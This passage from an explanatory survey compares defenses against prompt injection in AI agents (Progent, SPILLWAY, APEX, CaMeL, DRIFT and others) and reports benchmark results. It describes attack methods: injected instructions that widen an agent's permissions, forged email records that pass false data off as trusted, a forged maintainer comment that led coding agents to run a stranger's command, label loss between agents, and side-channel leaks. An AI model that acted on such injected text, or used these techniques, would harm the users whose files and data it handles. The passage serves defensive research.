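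Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them from the request before the agent reads anything else. Some requests can't be fully understood that early. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, and only the email shows which tools the agent will need. The model can therefore propose new rules as the agent works, but by then it may have read an injection.

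Progent handles this by comparing the old and new rules. Let A(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that a policy *P* allows. A program called an SMT solver, which can settle logical questions about formulas, determines whether

A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*)

If so, the new policy *P*′ allows nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the new policy adds a permission that someone has to approve. If the note in the invitation fooled the model into proposing a rule that allows file deletion, the solver would detect the added permission. In the tests, only 6% of updates added permissions, so a user would have few to approve.

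On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing utility. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another benchmark of attacks through tool results, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

For these tests, Shi and colleagues had the system approve every added permission, to simulate a careless user. This is a tough setting, but it also means the solver's check blocked nothing. The low rates depended on the rules the model wrote and how often it avoided adding bad ones. When the researchers kept the first set of rules throughout, the rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the model read any untrusted text. When a person reviewed the first rules and every added permission,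 no attack succeeded.

Because Progent doesn't track where data came from, it can't stop an attack that stays within the rules. If the employee asks the assistant to book the best hotel, and text on a hotel's web page causes the model to rate that hotel the best, Progent allows the booking because the call is permitted. Progent also doesn't check the agent's written answers.

### SPILLWAY

In all the designs so far, a language model plans or writes rules for each task, which takes time and adds a step where the model can make a mistake. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) tries to avoid this by using information that tools already provide. An email tool returns the sender's address in an address field, and a bank returns an account number in an account number field. Injected instructions usually arrive as free text, such as an email body.

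Before the agent sends, shares or pays anything, code checks the destination. The code allows any destination the user named. If a destination appears only in tool results, it must come from a field of the right type and must not also appear in free text. So the agent can reply to a colleague whose address is in the sender field, but it can't forward mail to an address that appears only in the body of a message.

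This lookup needs no plan. Separate rules cover other actions, and one blocks any deletion the user didn't ask for, which would protect the planning file.

The lookup also refuses some legitimate requests. If a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in the meeting notes, the lookup refuses because that address is in free text. A local language model can reconsider such refusals, but it can't block a call that the lookup has already allowed. Before the agent reads anything, a pattern filter removes text that looks like an injection, and the local model must not approve any destination that appears in the removed text. Lim and colleagues added this restriction because, without the filter, the local model approved a transfer to an attacker's account when the user had asked to pay a bill.

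The table shows average results for SPILLWAY and several other defenses on AgentDojo, across three small models and four environments. DRIFT checks each call against a plan, and ROPE has a model decide in advance which sources a task may use.

| Defense | Attack success rate | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 54.0% | 41.7% |
| MELON | 9.4% | 52.6% | 31.4% |
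| Progent | 3.1% | 43.7% | 37.1% |
| DRIFT | 1.6% | 46.0% | 45.3% |
| ROPE | 0.5% | 39.5% | 34.5% |
| SPILLWAY | 0% | 52.2% | 47.4% |

SPILLWAY added less than half a second per task. The comparison slightly disadvantages Progent and ROPE, because the same small models had to write their rules. It also slightly favors SPILLWAY, because its filter has a rule for the exact template that AgentDojo's standard attack uses. On the one model where the researchers tested SPILLWAY without the filter, the lookup and its accompanying rules still stopped every attack, so the filter isn't responsible for the zero attack success rate. The filter does explain part of the high utility under attack, because an agent that never reads the injection has less to distract it from the user's task.

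The lookup is weakest against an attacker who can write in a typed field, as anyone who sends an email can. The outsider who wrote the invitation is also its organizer, so their address would be in a field meant for addresses. A note asking the assistant to send the planning file "to the organizer" might pass the lookup. Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY on a version of AgentDojo in which the attacker was the sender. It blocked the only attack that worked on the undefended agent, but one blocked attack is very little evidence.

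### APEX

SPILLWAY can confirm that a payment is going to a genuine account, but not that it's the account the user meant. *APEX* (October 2026) addresses attacks that change which information the agent uses for an action the user requested. It is also meant to provide a single check that works however the injection arrives, including through tool descriptions and "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that users can add to an agent.

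APEX has a language model turn the user's request into a contract before the agent reads any untrusted text. The contract lists the permitted actions and specifies how the agent must determine each argument. If a user asks the agent to pay the largest overdue invoice in a spreadsheet, the contract requires the agent to read the spreadsheet, select the overdue row with the largest amount, and pay the account in that row. When the agent proposes a payment, APEX repeats the selection from its own record of the tool results and refuses payment to any other account. For the calendar request, the contract would permit only moving the meeting, so APEX would refuse the deletion.

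When a request leaves room for judgment, several values may satisfy the contract, so APEX also plants probes. For example, it might add an invented row to the spreadsheet with an amount too small to be selected correctly. If the agent still proposes to pay that account, something other than the user's request must have led it there, and APEX stops the payment. It can then give the task to a fresh agent that hasn't read the injection. If APEX can't place a probe without disrupting the task, it relies on the contract alone.

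With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model, no attack succeeded on five of the six benchmarks, and 0.56% succeeded on the sixth, which hides instructions in skills. Without attacks, the defended agent's utility on AgentDojo was 86.6%, compared with 88.7% for the undefended agent. The probes helped most against attacks through tool descriptions, 6.45% of which succeeded when the developers removed the probes. They made no difference on ASB because the contract alone stopped every attack.

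The AgentDojo figures also show that its standard attacks are now a weak test of a defense. Only 0.16% of them succeeded against spotlighting, which had higher utility than APEX, but the adapted attacks by Nasr and colleagues nearly always beat spotlighting. The difference between the two defenses was much clearer on ASB, where 51.13% of attacks succeeded against spotlighting and none against APEX. APEX's developers also tried three adaptive attacks, each on selected cases from a different benchmark, and none succeeded.

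A contract is only as accurate as the model's reading of the request, and a vague request may produce one that blocks legitimate work. Some requests, such as carrying out the to-do list in an email, can't be turned into a contract. APEX's developers suggest letting users set limits on who may supply instructions and what those instructions may authorize. The employee could then let messages from the records department authorize deleting old planning files, while an outsider's invitation could only propose a new time.

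## Tests and limits of outside controls

Most of the results for CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and similar controls come from AgentDojo, whose standard attacks predate them. Filters also did well against fixed attacks until Nasr and colleagues adapted the attacks to them. Nasr and colleagues didn't test controls that fix the agent's plan in advance, so it isn't fair to compare the 1% of attacks that got past Progent with the 90% that got past some filters.

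Narisetty and colleagues raised this objection in June 2026, complaining that hardly anyone had tried to beat permission checks. Progent's developers were a partial exception, since they attacked the language model that updates Progent's rules and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues don't predict that permission checks will fail as the filters did. An attacker can beat a filter with text that looks harmless, but beating a permission check means doing harm through actions that the policy allows, which may be much harder.

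### Progent on a small model

Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent on an agent running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, paired them with every injection task in the same environment, and ran the test three times. Their adaptive attack also targeted the model that updates the rules. It presented the harmful action as a necessary step that someone had already approved, to get the model to add a rule allowing it.

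In the table, utility is the share of user tasks the agent completed while under the fixed attack.

| Environment | Attack success, no defense | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Utility, no defense | Utility, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
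| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent stopped about five sixths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it cut utility by two fifths and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one overall. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the command sound routine may have made the agent less likely to obey it. If so, the 2.6% is due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defense. In banking, the adaptive attack did better by 1.8 points. They describe that difference as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than both standard deviations in their table, 0.7 and 1.3 points. Still, it amounts to only about eight successes in 216 trials instead of four, so it could easily be chance.

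The test has other weaknesses. The workspace results can't be used to judge Progent, because the small model ignored the injections there even without a defense. The same small model also wrote Progent's rules, whereas Progent's developers had used GPT-4o to write them. The three runs repeated the same tasks, so they show that the result is stable but not that it holds more widely. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and LaunchSafe builds its products on this kind of control. The authors acknowledge most of this and call the result a preliminary data point.

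### An attacker who rewrites the text

Ma and colleagues later ran a stronger test with AutoDojo, whose automated attacker rewrites an injection over six rounds. They tested both filters and outside controls with it, which makes the comparison much fairer. These are the results for an agent running GPT-4o-mini in three AgentDojo environments.

| Defense | Fixed attack | Adapted attack | Utility without attacks |
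|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 26.3% |

Some of the adapted rates are lower than the fixed ones because AutoDojo had to return a newly written text, even when the original worked better. A real attacker would use whichever text worked, so the higher rate in each row is the better guide.

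Outside controls did much better than filters in this test, but CaMeL's protection cut the share of tasks completed from 66.7% for the undefended agent to 26.3%. The drop was smaller with a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, from 77.2% to 52.6%.

DRIFT was the least stable of the four. The adapted attack more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT on all five models that Ma and colleagues tested, though the rate never exceeded 9.0%. DRIFT uses a language model to judge the agent's steps as the agent works, and an attacker can try to mislead that model. The rate against Progent rose on three of the five models, and the rate against CaMeL barely changed on any.

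The attacker practised against a cheaper substitute for the model that Progent and DRIFT use, so an attacker who practised against the real one might do better. The researchers ran each setting only once. Some of them had helped to build ROPE and DRIFT, although they had also helped to build PIGuard.

Lim and colleagues also tested SPILLWAY with AutoDojo's attack texts, but AutoDojo had tuned those texts against Progent. The test therefore measures whether those attacks transfer, not what an attacker could achieve by tuning texts against SPILLWAY directly.

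### Tasks that change along the way

AgentDojo may also make outside controls look more useful than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan partway. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, a planner can tell in advance that the agent must read the file and send the money. A control that holds the agent to its first plan loses little usefulness on such tasks.

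AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, averaging seven steps each. In every task, the agent has to follow at least one helpful instruction that it finds along the way. For example, a checkout page may contain an instruction to log in first, and the site may then email a code that the agent has to fetch.

| Defense | GPT-4o, utility | GPT-4o, attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro, utility | Gemini 2.5 Pro, attack success |
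|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 27.2% | 58.3% | 14.5% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% | 11.7% | 1.8% |
| Protect AI | 0% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL blocked every attack but completed no tasks, since its planner finishes the program before the agent sees the login page. Progent failed because the agents had about 33 tools on average, and the model that writes its rules made more mistakes with so many. Over a long task the mistakes added up until Progent blocked nearly every tool the agent still needed. Two of the three filters did about as badly, because they removed the helpful instructions along with the harmful ones.

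The attack was fixed, so there is reason to doubt the low attack success rates. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything. This kept many runs from stopping halfway, but it ruled out the obvious remedy of having a person approve the unexpected step. CaMeL also needs policies written for each environment, which would have taken so much work that Ma and colleagues left it out of their own AgentDyn tests.

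Not every outside control loses this much. In Ma and colleagues' test with GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 43.3% of AgentDyn tasks with ROPE and 46.7% with no defense, and 2.9% of adapted attacks succeeded against ROPE. With Progent, the agent completed only 6.7% of the tasks, and 12.7% of the attacks succeeded. ROPE's result is encouraging, but people who didn't build ROPE need to repeat the test.

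*INFUSE* (2026) gives the worst result for outside controls. The researchers adapted Progent and a design like CaMeL to agents that work through a command shell, then tested each on 200 combinations of attack and task per model. Neither control reduced the attack success rate by a statistically significant amount, and Progent cut utility by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which they measured it. The researchers limit their conclusion to their own adaptations. Rules about tools are also hard to apply to a shell, because that single tool can do almost anything.

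### False data and permitted actions

Narisetty and colleagues next wanted to know whether an attack could succeed using only actions the agent is authorized to take. A month later, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) described a class of attack that comes close to this. The attacker gives the agent false facts instead of an instruction, and makes them appear to come from a trusted source.

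An email tool returns each message as a record with several fields. The mail service fills in the sender's address, and whoever wrote the message controls the body. An attacker can write a body that imitates the end of one record and the start of another, with a colleague's name as the sender. A program that parses the result still finds one email, but a language model may read two. If *T* is the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text, the attack works when

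LLM( request, *T*, *U* + *A* ) ≈ LLM( request, *T* + *A*, *U* )

The imitation doesn't have to be exact, because a model doesn't parse punctuation strictly. The escaping that protects databases therefore doesn't protect the model. Without a defense, 31% to 43% of these attacks succeeded on six models when the data was in JSON, a common format for tool results.

During the attack, the agent is still trying to do what its user asked. In one demonstration, a user told a coding agent to apply only the fix recommended by a project's maintainer. A forged comment seemed to come from the maintainer, so the agent ran a stranger's command. The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

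Choi and colleagues then added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on an agent using GPT-5.2. Without added defenses, ordinary injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time, but the false-data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time. Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108 attacks. AlignmentCheck, which checks whether each action serves the user's request, reduced their success rate only to 45.4%, because the actions appeared to serve the request.

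Outside controls helped more, but not enough. Progent reduced the rate to 22.2%, mostly where a rule happened to restrict the detail the attacker had falsified. CaMeL's usual mode reduced it to 23.1%. Its strict mode stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent.

The best defense is to have ordinary code read the important fields before a model sees them. SPILLWAY, for example, takes a sender's address directly from the tool's output, so a forged sender in the body of an email never reaches its list of acceptable addresses. Adding random characters to the field names, so that an attacker can't predict them, lowered the attack success rate to 28.7% and left utility at 83.3%. It didn't stop attacks that added a false item to a list, such as an invented payment in an account history, when the agent had to total the whole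 list.

### Lost labels

Although CaMeL's design was sound, its usual mode did badly in that test because of a programming error. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result, the code failed to copy the label to the new value, so outside data passed the policies as if it were trusted. Choi and colleagues reported the error to CaMeL's developers.

Labels can also be wrong from the start, as when a user pastes a stranger's text into a trusted request. Narisetty and colleagues add that FIDES, as deployed, treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but it would block more legitimate work until someone added the labels.

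Labels are lost in a third way when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents and protected each with CaMeL, but without security policies. A user asked the first agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. The first agent had the second fetch the records, one of which contained an injection, and put the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the injection as a trusted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the records to an outsider.

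Each agent had followed its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, that any team of agents connected in this way has the same weakness if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their repair sends instructions and outside data through separate channels and passes the labels along with the data. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the repair. The 0.2% rate suggests that fixed attacks rarely hit this weakness, but an attacker who knew about it could target it.

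### Rules written by a model

The quality of Progent's rules depends on the language model that writes them. A rule that is too narrow stops the agent from finishing its work, as in AgentDyn, while one that is too broad can allow an attack.

If the first rules stay fixed, or a person approves each new permission, an injection can't widen the agent's permissions on its own. People can also write the rules for the tools that could do serious harm. The calendar assistant might have dozens of tools, but the company only needs to consider carefully the few that delete files, send data out or change who has access. A person can read a rule and notice that it is wrong before the agent runs, which nobody can do with a detector's weights.

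### When outside text has to drive the action

Outside controls work best when the user's request determines what the agent should do. When the request is to work through a to-do list or act on an email, the agent can't do the task unless the outside text influences its actions. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks a developer can secure.

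In tests by Ma and colleagues on tasks like these, 54.2% of adapted attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent got past PIGuard, compared with 8.3% for Progent and 4.2% for DRIFT. The advantage is somewhat less than the figures suggest, because Progent and DRIFT often limited the agent to reading on such tasks. There were also only 24 attack cases of this type.

Narrowing the channel, as FIDES does with its yes-or-no answers, helps with some of these tasks. For the rest, the usual approach is to ask the user.

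This has two drawbacks, the first of which is approval fatigue. Suppose an assistant asks an employee for approval 20 times a day and one request in 10,000 comes from an attack. The employee would see an attack about once in 500 working days, after approving nearly 10,000 harmless requests. Narisetty and colleagues expect people to become careless under such conditions, which seems very likely, but they argue this without measuring it.

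The second is that the request for approval may mislead the user. Choi and colleagues found that Claude in Chrome asked before clicking on a page but didn't say what it would click. The coding agents showed the command they proposed to run, with an explanation based on the forged comment. AlignmentCheck flagged 14 of the 108 attacks for human review but gave the right reason for only one, so a reviewer would usually have looked for the wrong problem.

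Ordinary code that displays the actual call can also show the true source of each detail. In the calendar example, the employee would see that the call would delete the planning file and that the file's name came from an outsider's invitation. The assistant should also ask for approval only rarely, perhaps only when untrusted data would determine an irreversible action.

### Side channels

An action can reveal a secret without containing it. Suppose the assistant's program opens an outsider's web page only if the planning file mentions a merger. The request contains no text from the file, so a filter that checks the request's contents lets it through. But the outsider runs the page's server and can tell whether the file mentions a merger by whether the request arrives.

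Each such observation gives one yes-or-no answer, so *k* of them can distinguish up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> possibilities. A six-digit security code has a million possible values, so 20 well-chosen observations would identify it.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind in their own system. In one, information escaped through an indirect dependency between values. In the other, the attacker triggered an error that leaked information. The developers also discuss a timing leak, which their implementation reduces. They conclude that CaMeL "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks".

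CaMeL limits these leaks because an attacker can influence which branch the finished program takes but can't add a new one, so the program must already contain a suitable branch. A stricter control can also label everything that happens after a decision with the sources of that decision. CaMeL's strict mode tracks such indirect influence, but it completed only 36.5% of the tasks in the tests by Choi and colleagues.

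### Misleading answers

No check on actions stops a poisoned document from giving an employee the wrong retention period for planning files, and CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of harm. Lim and colleagues say that checking an action's destination cannot cover text in an answer or injected text that the agent sends to a legitimate recipient. If the employee asks the assistant to email a summary of the invitation to the whole team, every address is correct, but the attacker's false claim still reaches everyone.

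Provenance labels could help a little. Choi and colleagues extended CaMeL's policies to cover data that flows into the final answer, and an application could use the same labels to mark which statements came from outside the company. The employee would then know where the retention period came from, but would still have to find out whether it was true. Marking outside text adds nothing when the whole task is to summarize an outsider's email.

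### How filters and policies fail

A filter misclassifies some texts, and an attacker can search for one that it wrongly lets through. The attack succeeds if any text *x* gets past the filter and makes the agent produce an outcome in *G*, the set of outcomes the attacker wants.

With a fixed policy, let A(*u*) be the set of actions it allows for the user's request *u*. An attack through the agent's actions can succeed only if

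A(*u*) ∩ *G* ≠ ∅

This condition doesn't include the attacker's text, so rewording the text doesn't help if the policy allows nothing the attacker wants. But the policy won't stop an attacker who gets the model to do something harmful that it allows. The text matters again when it can change the policy, for example when a model updates the rules after reading a document. It also matters when it loses its label and the next agent treats it as part of *u*.

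Lim and colleagues prove that SPILLWAY's address lookup returns the same result however the attacker rewords a message, provided the attacker can write only in free-text fields. Measurements by Ma and colleagues are consistent with this. Rewording the text helped attackers most against filters, helped somewhat against DRIFT, whose judge reads what the agent reads, and hardly affected CaMeL.

There is still little evidence on how well outside controls withstand a determined attacker. AutoDojo's attacker had six rounds, while the search attack by Nasr et al. had up to 800 queries. Neither Ma et al. nor Narisetty et al. used human attackers or the model's weights. It has also been argued, but not yet shown, that companies can write policies that leave attackers nothing useful and still let agents do their work. AgentDyn and the data injection attacks are evidence that this is hard.

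A gap in a policy can also do more damage than a filter's mistake, because an attack that exploits it tends to work every time and against every company that uses the same rule. But the company can usually close the gap once someone finds it, as with the missing label in CaMeL. Retraining a detector on the texts that fooled it gives less lasting protection because the attacker can run the search again to find new ones, as Ma and colleagues point out.
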